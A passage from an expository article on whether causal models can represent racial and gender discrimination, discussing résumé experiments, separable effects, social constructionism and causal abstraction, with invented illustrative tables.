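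Weinberger's better objection is that perceived race cannot always replace race in a causal graph. Suppose that race affects hiring both through qualifications and through the employer's reaction. If we replace "race" with "the employer's perception of race", the arrow to qualifications becomes false, because what this employer thinks today cannot have kept the applicant out of a good school ten years ago. A model that covers both routes therefore needs both variables. Greiner and Rubin can avoid the problem only by leaving out the route through qualifications, as their choice of starting time does.

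The sharpest disagreement is about people whose race others misperceive. Weinberger thinks it is useful for a causal model to require that perceptions of race be accurate, because discrimination normally relies on people's ability to identify one another's race. On this view, a white applicant who is rejected because the employer thinks he is Black has not suffered racial discrimination. Weinberger concedes that this may be controversial.

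Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, argue against explaining racial discrimination by race at all. An employer sees the name Jamal, assumes that the applicant is Black and rejects him. The employer would have the same belief and do the same thing whether Jamal was Black or white. Jamal's being Black cannot explain the rejection if he is white, so Singh and Wodak conclude that the employer's attitudes are the better explanation even if he is Black.

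American courts disagree about such cases. Nathanial Burrage, a Black employee of FedEx, sued under Title VII after colleagues harassed him as a "Mexican". The court sided with FedEx, reasoning that Title VII has no provision for people "wrongly perceived to be of a certain national origin". Other courts have protected people in similar positions.

Singh and Wodak are right that the white Jamal has suffered discrimination. It would be strange to excuse an employer because he was wrong about his victim's race. But when the employer is right, race can still be an earlier cause of the rejection, acting through perceived race. Fires cause smoke alarms to go off even though steam can set them off in the same way. Similarly, the Black Jamal's race may be part of the reason he has that name, and the name may lead the employer to believe he is Black and reject him. Weinberger could therefore drop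 the requirement that perceived race be accurate when deciding who has suffered discrimination, and keep it when explaining why Black people suffer it so much more often.

Some such distinction is needed to make sense of the résumé experiments. Their applicants are fictitious, so an employer who thinks that "Lakisha" is a Black woman is always mistaken. Weinberger argues that the experiment is still informative because real applicants with such names usually are Black, which makes the name a reliable signal outside the experiment even though it is unreliable inside it.

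### Is race separate from its signals?

This answer assumes that race is distinct from its signals. Someone who thinks that race is socially constructed might object that nothing is left of race without names, appearance and the other features by which people recognise it. Weinberger replies by comparing race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a forgery that looks almost the same, and the value they put on authenticity is a social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The certificate and the catalogue entry are signals of authenticity, and a painting can be authentic without them.

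The comparison shows that a social status can be more than its signs, but not that names are merely signs of race. Whether a painting is authentic depends on who painted it, not on the catalogue. On some theories of race, however, having a name like Jamal is part of what it is to be Black. Mossé and colleagues argue that if such theories are right, a model cannot treat race and names as variables that can be changed separately, and that Weinberger's proposal does not adequately address this problem. The proposal is easier to defend if race depends on ancestry or on how a society classifies people, because a Black man named Greg is then still Black.

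Weinberger identifies another limit, which applies even if race and its signals are separate. A name on a résumé is one isolated signal, but in person a researcher might have to change an unlimited number of them. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a performance in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many people in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original. Viewers may react differently to a man who smiles as much as Clinton did, so this reaction may not show that she was unaffected by sexism. A fairer comparison might require the actor to smile less, and then perhaps to change his voice and jokes too. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals becomes large and open-ended, the question of what gender caused no longer has a clear meaning.

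The proposal also does not help to separate race from class. Weinberger writes that it contains "no means" of doing so, because anyone who chooses which signals to change has already decided which ones belong to race. For example, an experimenter who uses names to signal race must still decide whether a name's association with poverty is part of that signal or a confounder.

### What a gap, or no gap, establishes

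A gap in callbacks in a well-run résumé experiment shows that the names affected these employers' decisions. If the names conveyed nothing relevant apart from race, the gap also shows that employers treated applicants differently because of the race they perceived. It does not show why, since an employer who dislikes Black people and one who uses race to guess at an applicant's productivity could produce the same gap. The experiment also measures discrimination only at the callback stage, between applicants with equal qualifications, so it leaves out whatever kept people from getting those qualifications.

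If callback rates do not differ between the two groups of names, employers may have ignored race when they chose whom to call. But they may instead have failed to link the names to a race, as might have happened with Maurice and Jerome, or an address or college on every résumé may have suggested the same race regardless of the name. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a gap. With 200 résumés in each group instead of about 2,400, the standard error of the gap in the 2004 experiment would have been about 2.7 points, so a true gap of 3.2 points could easily have been mistaken for chance.

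An average of zero can also conceal discrimination in both directions. Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant average difference between male and female applicants, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. One company's preference for women does not undo the harm to a woman whom another company rejected because of her sex.

The same experiments show little about why any one applicant was rejected. If the 2004 percentages are exact, about 94 of every 100 résumés with Black names got no callback. If every employer who called a Black-named applicant would also have called the same applicant under a white name, then 3.2 of those 94 missed a callback because of the name. If none of those employers would have called the applicant under a white name, the figure is 9.65. So between 3% and 10% of the rejected Black-named applicants would have had a callback under a white name,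 but the data don't identify which ones.

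## Changing one component of race or gender at a time

Résumé experiments change an applicant's name but not her neighbourhood, schooling or way of speaking, which also tend to differ by race. Some of these traits could have been different for the same woman with the same ancestors. Researchers can therefore study the effects of those traits without deciding whether she could have been white, but it is less clear what the results imply about the effect of race itself.

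### Race as a bundle

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) proposes that researchers treat race as a bundle of separate elements instead of one unchangeable trait. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes a description that counts skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. Under this approach, a researcher picks an element that matters for her question and that someone could change, then estimates its effect.

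Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), list three problems with race as a treatment: nobody can manipulate it, everything else about a person comes after it, and its meaning is unstable. But some components of race, which they call sticks, can change during a person's life. For example, a family can move to a new neighbourhood. Because the move happens at a particular time, a researcher can adjust for the parents' education and anything else that came before it. Wasow and Sen call these solutions partial.

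The proposal supports two kinds of study. In one, researchers expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, and record how they respond, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. In the other, they compare members of the same racial group who differ in one component of race. For example, if a city held a lottery for flats in a richer neighbourhood, researchers could compare the Black families who won with those who lost. The difference in their outcomes would be the effect of being offered a flat there, for Black families who enter such lotteries.

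A component of race can matter more in one country than in another. Wasow and Sen cite research in which skin tone explained more of the economic variation than ethnoracial categories did in Haiti, where most people identify as Black. The categories mattered more in Guatemala, which is more evenly divided between Indigenous and Mestizo people.

Wasow and Sen recommend sticks that are part of race, track it closely and can change. Surnames track race closely. In their figures, about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 98% of people named Yoder are white. A surname therefore gives a recruiter a good cue to an applicant's likely race. But the more closely a stick tracks race, the less it varies within a racial group, and comparisons within a group depend on that variation.

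### Why the sticks may not add up

The effects of the components of race may not add up to the effect of race. Suppose recruiters read an applicant's name and also hear her voice on a recorded message. The table gives invented callback rates.

| | Voice typical of white speakers | Voice typical of Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Name typical of white applicants | 10% | 9% |
| Name typical of Black applicants | 9% | 5% |

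These recruiters rarely draw a conclusion from one cue, but they do when both agree. Changing the name and the voice together lowers the callback rate by 5 percentage points. A researcher who starts from the top left cell and changes each cue separately finds two effects of 1 point, which add up to 2. If she starts from the bottom right cell, she finds two effects of 4 points, which add up to 8. If she starts from the top left cell and changes one cue and then the other, the two steps do add up to 5, but 4 of those points seem to come from whichever cue she changed second.

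She can solve this problem for two cues by testing all four combinations, but ten sticks with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Nobody has a complete list of the sticks, so even a perfect set of experiments on the known ones would not give the effect of the whole bundle.

A component of race can also affect people's decisions in more than one way. Rose (2022) models decision-makers who use features such as skin colour and speech both to judge which racial group someone belongs to and to make decisions directly. Rose therefore recommends measuring how much a feature changes the race that people perceive. Suppose that an accent raises the share of listeners who take a speaker for Black by 60 percentage points and lowers wage offers by 6% on average, while a slightly darker photograph raises the share of viewers who do so by 15 points and lowers offers by 1.5%. The accent's effect on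 offers is four times as large, but if both features work only through perceived race, the penalty for being perceived as Black is 10% in both cases.

Critics have also questioned whether studies of cues change any component of race. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the constructivist approach but suspects that researchers are really manipulating the conditions under which people encounter race. This describes a résumé experiment fairly, because the experiment changes nothing about any applicant. It fits the housing lottery less well, because the winning families can move.

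Weinberger goes further and argues that an account based on components cannot explain even simple tests for discrimination. If a name were just one component of race, a gap in callbacks would show only that employers care about names, not that they respond to the race a name signals. Sen and Wasow's approach is therefore more convincing when a component matters in its own right, as a neighbourhood does for a child's health, than when it matters as a clue to something else.

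### How much of a gap would remain

Policymakers often want to know how to reduce a gap between racial groups, and they may not need to know the effect of race to do that. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) explain that they wanted a causal interpretation of racial disparities that does not involve imagining a change to race itself. They instead ask how much of the gap would remain if income, for example, had the same distribution in both groups.

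Let R be 1 for the group with worse health and 0 for the other group, let X be income, and let Y be 1 if a person develops some disease. If group 1 had group 0's distribution of income, its average risk would be

Σ E[Y | R = 1, x] P(x | R = 0)

For each level of income x, the formula multiplies the risk among members of group 1 at that level by the proportion of group 0 at that level. Adding these products gives group 1's new average risk. Here is an invented example with two levels of income.

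| | Proportion with low income | Risk at low income | Risk at high income | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| Group 0 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.114 |
| Group 1 with group 0's incomes | 20% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.140 |

The original gap is 0.200 − 0.114 = 0.086. If group 1 had group 0's incomes, its risk would be (0.2 × 0.30) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.140, and the gap would fall by about 70%, to 0.026. The size of the reduction depends on whose incomes change. If group 0 had group 1's incomes instead, its risk would rise to 0.165 and the gap would be 0.035.

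No one's race changes in this calculation, so it doesn't matter whether a member of group 1 could have belonged to group 0. For the same reason, researchers need not adjust for common causes of race and health. But they must assume that income and health have no unmeasured common causes within group 1. Suppose childhood illness has kept many people in group 1 poor and done lasting harm to their health. If the 30% of the group whose incomes rise would then have a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the group's average would fall only to 0.155, leaving a gap of 0.041. Researchers with records of childhood illness could apply the formula separately to people with and without it.

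The formula also needs members of group 1 at every income level found in group 0. In the invented town that illustrated Tolbert's argument, no Black applicants came from the wealthiest families, but 180 of the 800 white applicants did. The formula would therefore have no interview rate for 22.5% of the new distribution. VanderWeele and Robinson avoid the objection that race cannot change, but their approach still has the problem of empty cells.

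The remaining gap of 0.026 could reflect worse treatment by doctors, but also differences in wealth or pollution that income does not capture, so it does not measure the direct effect of race or the amount of discrimination. The calculation also does not show why group 1 is poorer. Even if discrimination by employers were the whole reason, equalizing incomes would still reduce the gap to 0.026.

The effect of income is also ambiguous until a researcher says when and how income changes. VanderWeele and Robinson stress that the coefficient on race means something different depending on whether a study controls for socioeconomic status early or late in life. More money for a child's parents might affect the child's growth, while a pay rise at 50 comes too late for that. The source of the income can matter too, since someone who earns more by working nights might become less healthy.

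### Nicotine and the rest of the cigarette

The components of a cigarette are easier to separate than those of race. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) develop an example of Pearl's in which a company is about to sell cigarettes without nicotine. Researchers want to predict how many heart attacks these cigarettes would cause, but their only data come from a trial that randomly assigned smokers to quit or continue smoking.

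Let A be smoking, M high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. Robins and Richardson split A into nicotine, N, and everything else in the cigarette, O. Everyone in the trial has both or neither, so N = O = A. Data on people with O = 1 and N = 0 don't exist, but the researchers can still work out what would happen to them if three things are true:

- Nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure.
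- The rest of the cigarette has no effect on blood pressure.
- Blood pressure and heart attacks have no unmeasured common causes.

People who smoke the new cigarettes would then have high blood pressure as often as quitters do. At a given blood pressure, they would have heart attacks as often as ordinary smokers do. With invented figures, the prediction looks like this:

| | High blood pressure | Heart attacks among those with it | Heart attacks among those without it | All heart attacks |
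|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7.0% |
| Quitters | 20% | 6% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Nicotine-free smokers (predicted) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% |

Removing the nicotine prevents 1 heart attack per 100 smokers, and removing everything else as well prevents another 3.2. Statisticians call these separable effects, because each is the effect of a part of the treatment that someone could change separately.

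The arithmetic is the same as in the income example, with smoking in place of race and blood pressure in place of income. But VanderWeele and Robinson's calculation involves changing income directly, whereas nobody in the cigarette example has to set anyone's blood pressure. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, count this as an advantage because it is often unclear what setting such an intermediate variable would mean. They also point out that researchers can test the prediction. Once the new cigarettes exist, a trial can assign people to smoke them, and if the heart attack rate isn't 6%, at least one assumption is wrong.

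For this to work, N and O have to be real things. Anyone can define two variables that always equal A and call them its parts, but Robins and colleagues note that an experimenter who doesn't know what the variables stand for could not run the trial, even in principle. To check whether the split is complete, they suggest comparing the outcomes of people assigned both N and O with those of people assigned A itself, since a difference could mean that A has a part that neither N nor O includes.

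A treatment can also work by two routes without having two parts. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine raises blood pressure by acting on cells in the neck and separately damages the arteries of the heart. To block only the first route, a doctor might put a microscopic cage around the cells in the neck. But in their example the body also makes its own nicotine, which the cage would block too, so chemists would have to tag the nicotine in cigarettes and design a cage that blocks only the tagged kind. Robins and Richardson leave open whether this is a legitimate intervention or a sign that the question has no practical meaning. The effects of a recruiter's belief that an applicant is Black may be just as hard to separate, because that one belief might make him both doubt her ability and worry about how customers will react.

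If parts that always occur together affect the same intermediate variable, the data cannot show their separate effects on it. Suppose that nicotine and tar both affect a smoker's lungs, and that lung damage affects blood pressure and the heart. A trial in which nobody had tar alone cannot show how damaged the lungs would be with only tar. Similarly, a child's schooling may depend both on her neighbourhood and on how teachers react to her skin colour. If every Black child in a dataset lived in a poor neighbourhood and every white child in a rich one, the data could not show the separate effects of neighbourhood and teachers' reactions on schooling. Real neighbourhoods are less strictly divided, and Black children in rich ones and white children in poor ones supply some of the missing combinations.

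### Basketball, bicycles and test-takers

Suk and Lyu apply separable effects to attributes that nobody can assign. One of their examples is an algebra question about basketball from a 1980s SAT maths test, which about 27% more males than females answered correctly. Another, from New York State's 2019 Algebra I exam, required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Students still learning English might not know this, however good they are at algebra.

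For the basketball question, Suk and Lyu replace gender with exposure to sports that boys mostly play. Let Y(e) be 1 if a test-taker would answer correctly with exposure e, where e is 1 for high and 0 for low, and let θ be ability in algebra. The question is unfair in their sense if, at some level of ability,

P(Y(1) = 1 | θ) ≠ P(Y(0) = 1 | θ)

An experimenter could try to change exposure by giving some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and others an irrelevant or confusing lesson.

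The bicycle question needs two components because weak English can also stop students from learning algebra. Vocabulary, v, affects the answer directly, while understanding of lessons taught in English, k, affects it only through algebra ability. Suk and Lyu compare the chances of a correct answer under two values of v, holding k fixed, among students who would have the same ability at that value of k. Teaching students what "bi-" and "tri-" mean would change v, and teaching them maths in their first language would change k. Only the effect of v counts as unfair, since an algebra test is supposed to detect differences in algebra ability.

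Suk and Lyu assume that each component matches group membership exactly, which lets them estimate these effects without running the experiments. Under this assumption, every boy has high exposure to the relevant sports and every girl has low exposure, which they think was probably true in the 1980s. That is hard to believe, since many American girls played basketball at school by then. Suppose that 80% of boys and 30% of girls knew the rules, and that knowing them raised a student's chance of answering correctly by 20 percentage points. Boys would then do 10 points better than girls of equal ability, and a researcher who used gender as a proxy for exposure would report half the true effect. If the components don't match, Suk and Lyu recommend treating each observed combination as its own category.

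They also assume that no other irrelevant component of gender affects the answer, and say it is difficult to imagine one. But girls might have been less willing to guess, for example, or a question about a sport associated with boys might have put them off even if they knew the rules. The estimate compares boys and girls of equal ability, using the same formula that researchers would use for the effect of gender itself, so it cannot distinguish these explanations from exposure. Attributing the gap to exposure therefore depends on the assumptions.

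Suk and Lyu tested their estimation methods on simulated data, running each condition 500 times. The table shows how often the methods reported an effect when there was none, and when there was a constant effect large enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 62%. "One component" refers to cases like the basketball question, and "two components" to cases like the bicycle question.

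| Test-takers | One component, no effect | One component, real effect | Two components, no effect | Two components, real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 46.8% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 79.4% | 0.4% | 33.8% |
| 4,000 | 2.8% | 97.4% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

False alarms were rare, but with 1,000 test-takers, the method for two components missed most real effects. These results assume that the researcher knows each person's true ability. The results were similar when Suk and Lyu estimated ability from 60 other questions, but differed more when they used only 30. The simulated components always matched group membership, so the simulation shows how well the methods work if that assumption holds, but not whether it holds.

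Suk and Lyu also analysed the answers of 2,200 American adults to a 12-question maths test. Two questions used words for numbers, such as "quarter" in a problem about taxi fares and "dozen" in one about a bookseller. After adjusting for income and college education, they found that vocabulary affected the answers of people with equal mathematical ability (p = 0.003 for the taxi question and 0.012 for the bookseller question). Two standard methods that detect only associations flagged the same questions.

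This is some evidence that the wording hindered people, though those with large vocabularies may also have had better schooling, which a record of college degrees only partly measures. It does not test the move from an attribute to its component, because Suk and Lyu divided people by whether they scored at least half marks for vocabulary and assumed that this matched the division between strong and weak English-language backgrounds. They had no comparable data for the basketball or bicycle questions.

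Exposure to sport is ambiguous. A girl could play basketball for years, watch it on television or sit through a ten-minute lesson, and Suk and Lyu's consistency assumption requires that these versions have the same effect. That is plausible if the question only requires knowing how many points a basket is worth. It is less plausible if boys did better because they felt comfortable with the subject, since a short lesson is unlikely to make girls equally comfortable. Researchers could compare the versions of exposure in an experiment much more easily than they could compare versions of being a boy.

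Suk and Lyu acknowledge that even a clear answer would cover only the effect of exposure to sport on a test score, not the whole effect of gender. Testers who only want to know whether to drop the question don't need to divide gender into parts. They could give a randomly chosen half of the students the same algebra problem with basketball replaced by another topic, and see whether the gap between boys and girls shrinks.

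## Social construction and the demand for separable variables

A researcher who studies one component of gender, such as exposure to sport, assumes that she can change it and leave the rest of gender unchanged. Some social constructionists reject this assumption because they hold that many features researchers treat as effects of race or gender, or as separate influences to hold fixed, are part of what race and gender are. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann use this idea to argue that race and sex do not fit into causal models the way drugs and diets do.

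### Thin and thick constructionism

Social constructionists about race believe that racial categories come from social practices rather than from natural divisions between people. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) traces the American racial categories to slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation. Socially created categories can still have real effects, just as money does.

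Constructionists disagree about how much a racial category includes. On a thin view, a person's race is a matter of ancestry, skin colour or similar traits, and society only decides which traits count and where to draw the lines. On this view, a woman in the United States needs only the right ancestors to be Black. On a thick view, being Black also means having a certain social position, which might include other people's expectations, a higher risk of arrest and a greater chance of growing up in a poor neighbourhood. Someone with the same ancestors in a society that ignored ancestry would not be Black in the thick sense.

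Mossé and colleagues discuss Sally Haslanger's thick definition of gender. It holds, roughly, that someone is a woman if society subordinates her in some respect (economic, legal, political or social) and singles her out for this because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Haslanger accepts that a society without this hierarchy would have females but no women in this sense.

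A thin constructionist can draw a causal arrow from race to neighbourhood, because a person's ancestry is distinct from their address. For a thick constructionist, the arrow may connect a whole to one of its parts. Haslanger's definition of a woman requires only that society subordinate her in some respect. So although it may seem to make it true by definition that women fare worse than men, it leaves open whether a particular employer turned a woman down because she is a woman.

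### The modularity objection

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

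Pearl's model of the case has one equation for an applicant's choice of department, D, and one for admission, A, where S is sex:

- D = f(S)
- A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher holds D fixed and changes S. This requires modularity, which means that she can change each variable without directly changing the others, and that the remaining equations still hold afterwards. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and choice of department are separate in this way. In their phrase, "math is a male-y thing": being the sort of person whom others expect to do maths is part of what it is to be a man in our society. Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

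1. To show that sex caused an applicant's rejection, a causal model often has to include both sex and the features the researcher wants to hold fixed, such as department.
2. Causal models require modularity, so a change to one variable must not itself be a change to another.
3. Sex, as a social category, consists partly of those features.
4. A change to sex is therefore also a change to some of them, and no intervention changes sex alone.
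5. So a causal model cannot express the claim that sex caused the rejection.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain step 3 by comparing sex with religion. If a researcher looks for the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome while holding fixed whether people attend mass, believe in the resurrection and accept the pope's authority, it is hard to say what "Catholic" still refers to. A cause comes before its effect, as a rock is thrown before a window breaks. Going to mass is part of being Catholic, so it is neither a cause nor an effect of being Catholic in this sense. Similarly, a chemist who removes a hydrogen nucleus from a water molecule is left with a hydroxide ion, and can't use it to study how water behaves without that nucleus. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that nobody could measure the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after setting aside each country's history, language and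 institutions.

Some Catholics never go to mass. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine one, Clara, who has not been since she was six, and they grant that a researcher could describe her to an employer and record the response. But their claim is about Catholicism as a whole category. If all Catholics gave up Sunday mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism would be a different religion, and nobody could assume that it would affect people's lives as it does now.

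The size of the change therefore matters. Sending employers 5,000 invented résumés doesn't alter what it means to be Black in America, and persuading ten women to apply to a maths department doesn't alter what it means to be a woman. Changes this small may leave the other equations in a model nearly the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that researchers care about individuals like Clara only as evidence of general relations. But a general relation can be about society as it is today. The claim that American employers call back fewer applicants with Black names is general, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a society without racial inequality.

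The objection has more force against predictions about large changes. When VanderWeele and Robinson estimate how far a health gap would shrink if two racial groups had the same incomes, they assume the risk of disease at each level of income would stay the same. Kohler-Hausmann questions this assumption. If Black and white Americans had equal incomes, doctors might come to treat Black patients differently, and the old risks would no longer apply. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to other variables too. A scholarship that raises one student's wages might do much less for each student if everyone received it.

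### Reading the same file

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* applies the objection to studies of perceived race. A prosecutor reads a file about an arrest and decides whether to file charges. Let D be the race the prosecutor perceives, with b for Black and w for white, let X be the rest of the file, such as the number of previous arrests, and let Y be 1 if the prosecutor files charges. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

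E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

The two files are identical except for race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the same record can mean different things depending on the arrestee's race. If the prosecutor believes police arrest Black people more readily, a record with no prior arrests will seem more impressive when the arrestee is Black.

In an example with invented numbers, the prosecutor thinks that half the arrestees of each race are habitual offenders. He also thinks that 60% of Black arrestees who are not habitual offenders have clean records, compared with 10% of those who are. For white arrestees, he thinks the figures are 90% and 40%. A clean record then raises his estimate of the probability that a Black arrestee is not a habitual offender from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%. For a white arrestee, it raises the estimate from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 69%.

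Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore prefer to write the effect as

E[Y(D = b D_X = b_x) − Y(D = w D_X = w_x)]

Here b_x is the record as the prosecutor understands it when it belongs to a Black person, and w_x is the same record when it belongs to a white person. They leave out the comma because they think the prosecutor responds to a whole person, not to a race and a record that then interact. Their analogy is that nobody would explain the effect of reading the word "effect" as an interaction between "e" and "ffect".

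Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research. Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reported that people are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found that people were more likely to classify someone wearing high-status clothes as white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that perceiving race is often part of perceiving the rest of a situation, and vice versa.

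This evidence shows that each perception influences the other, which we would also expect if they were separate and one caused the other. The prosecutor's example does not require new notation either, because an ordinary equation Y = g(D, X) allows the effect of a record to depend on race in any way. The race and the number of arrests printed in the file can vary separately, and the prosecutor forms his estimate after reading both. An experimenter could change only the race in the file and measure the result, but she could not claim that the two arrestees seem alike to the prosecutor in every respect except race. To make them seem equally law-abiding, she would have to give them different records.

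### What the objection proves

It is easy to confuse the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination with the weaker claim that researchers cannot use them to detect discrimination without making moral judgements about which people to compare. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann come close to the stronger claim when they recommend studying discrimination with "constitutive diagrams", which show what makes up a social category, instead of causal graphs. But in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, they say explicitly that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, and they ask researchers to state and defend the theories of race and fair treatment on which each test relies.

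Kohler-Hausmann had already accepted some causal claims about such cases. In a 1984 television sketch, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York as "Mr. White", and a shopkeeper refuses to take his money for a newspaper. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that Murphy would have had to pay without the make-up. But she denies that this makes the shopkeeper's behaviour discriminatory, since the same kind of causal claim would be true of a shopkeeper who gave free newspapers only to people without freckles. Discrimination, she argues, is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes and condemns an act, as "cruel" does. (This use of "thick" is unrelated to thick constructionism.) To apply the word, we need to know what being Black or white means in a society and what people owe one another in light of it.

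She also shows how hard it is to make two applicants equal. A researcher who wants a Black and a white applicant to have the same education might give both a high school diploma. But in a segregated city, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. The researcher could name a mostly white school, a mostly Black school or one of the few integrated ones, but any of them would suggest different things about the two applicants.

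Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a related argument to support thick constructionism itself. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but we wouldn't consider this a wrong like sex discrimination. They infer that sex must be more than a bodily trait, but this does not follow. Serving pork to a guest can be an insult because of the guest's religion, even though the religion is not part of the pork. Similarly, a thin constructionist can say that centuries of mistreatment explain why it is wrong to reject people for their ancestry, without treating that history as part of anyone's ancestry.

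The weaker conclusion doesn't depend on thick constructionism, and studies of prosecutors support it. Johann Gaebler and co-authors found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the alleged offences and previous arrests were the same, and took this as evidence that race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite a study in which prosecutors charged white people arrested for minor offences more often than Black people with the same alleged offences and number of previous arrests. Whether those prosecutors discriminated against white people depends on how they ought to read a record. If they may allow for the fact that police arrest Black people more readily, the same record is weaker evidence against a Black person, and the difference in charging may be fair. If they must take every record at face value, the difference is unfair. More data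 on charging rates could make the estimate more precise but would not show which rule is right.

### A pigeon that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues reply to the stronger conclusion while granting both thick constructionism and the need for modularity. They reject only the assumption that all the relevant variables must appear in one model, at one level of detail.

Their example, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Someone shows it a crimson card, and it pecks. We can say that it pecked because the card was crimson or because the card was red. A single model with separate variables for colour and shade would not be modular, because nobody can turn a red card blue without changing its shade. Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models:

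- In the fine model, the card's shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) affects whether the pigeon pecks.
- In the coarse model, the card's colour (red or blue) affects whether the pigeon pecks.

An alignment, written τ, is a function that translates values in the fine model into values in the coarse one. Here it translates crimson and scarlet into red, cyan and turquoise into blue, and pecking into pecking. An alignment can be arbitrary, since nothing in the definition forbids grouping crimson with cyan. A useful one also has to be causally consistent, which means that for every intervention I in the fine model,

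τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

On the left, we intervene in the fine model, find the probabilities of the results and translate them. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the coarse model. For example, setting the shade to scarlet makes the pigeon peck. Scarlet translates into red, and setting the colour to red in the coarse model also makes the pigeon peck. The two sides agree for all four shades, so the coarse model is a causal abstraction of the fine one.

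A second pigeon pecks only at crimson. Under the same alignment, setting the shade to crimson makes this pigeon peck, but setting it to scarlet does not. No coarse model can match both results, so "red" has no single effect on this pigeon, just as total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

### Gender and race as coarse variables

For gender, the fine model contains features such as a person's name, pronouns, clothes and education. The coarse model contains gender and an outcome, such as whether an employer offers an interview. The alignment specifies which combinations of features amount to being a man or a woman, and researchers can change it to fit their theory of gender. No single feature has to be enough, but Mossé and colleagues find it plausible that someone who had lived as a man would have changed gender after changing her name from Andrew to Anne, using female pronouns,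 wearing skirts and make-up, and enrolling at a women's college. The fine model for race would have a different list, perhaps ancestry, skin colour, name, school and social position.

Modularity prevents researchers from mistaking part of a change for one of its effects. This mistake can occur only between variables in the same model, so Mossé and colleagues require modularity only within each model. A researcher can change the name without changing the college in the fine model, and can change gender without thereby making the employer's decision in the coarse one. Neither model contains both gender and name, so she never has to change one while holding the other fixed. Changing the broader variable does bring some change in its parts, but this is harmless, as it is under Woodward's amended conditions for an intervention.

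The two levels also help with a case Kohler-Hausmann uses, in which a man and a woman with identical résumés attend interviews in identical skirts. If everything has to go in one model, a researcher who varies gender and holds the skirt fixed implies that clothing is no part of gender. That would be strange if she is studying how employers punish men who dress like women. With two models, she can say that clothing is part of gender and still compare women in skirts with men in skirts, because she thinks employers should treat them alike.

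This reply works only if race and gender consist of more basic features. Some constructionists might say that race, gender and class each help to make up the others, so none of them can be broken down into more basic features. Mossé and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, although they suggest that one could treat race as part of gender in one study and gender as part of race in another.

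The outcome must not be part of the category either. On Haslanger's definition, being a woman consists partly in having a subordinate position, and low pay may be one form of subordination. A coarse model with an arrow from gender to women's pay nationwide might then break modularity again, because the pay gap would be both an effect of gender and part of it. A single employer's decision whether to call a woman back is a safer outcome, because few people would count it as part of her gender.

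### Greg from Howard and Jamal from Harvard

The harder question is whether race is like redness for the first pigeon or the second. Mossé and colleagues point out that one could change the race a résumé suggests by replacing the name Greg with Jamal, or Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. These changes may have different effects. The table gives invented callback rates.

| Name and university | Race the résumé suggests | Callback rate | Change from Greg at Harvard |
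|---|---|---|---|
| Greg, Harvard | white | 12% | – |
| Jamal, Harvard | Black | 10% | −2 points |
| Greg, Howard | Black | 7% | −5 points |
| Jamal, Howard | Black | 6% | −6 points |

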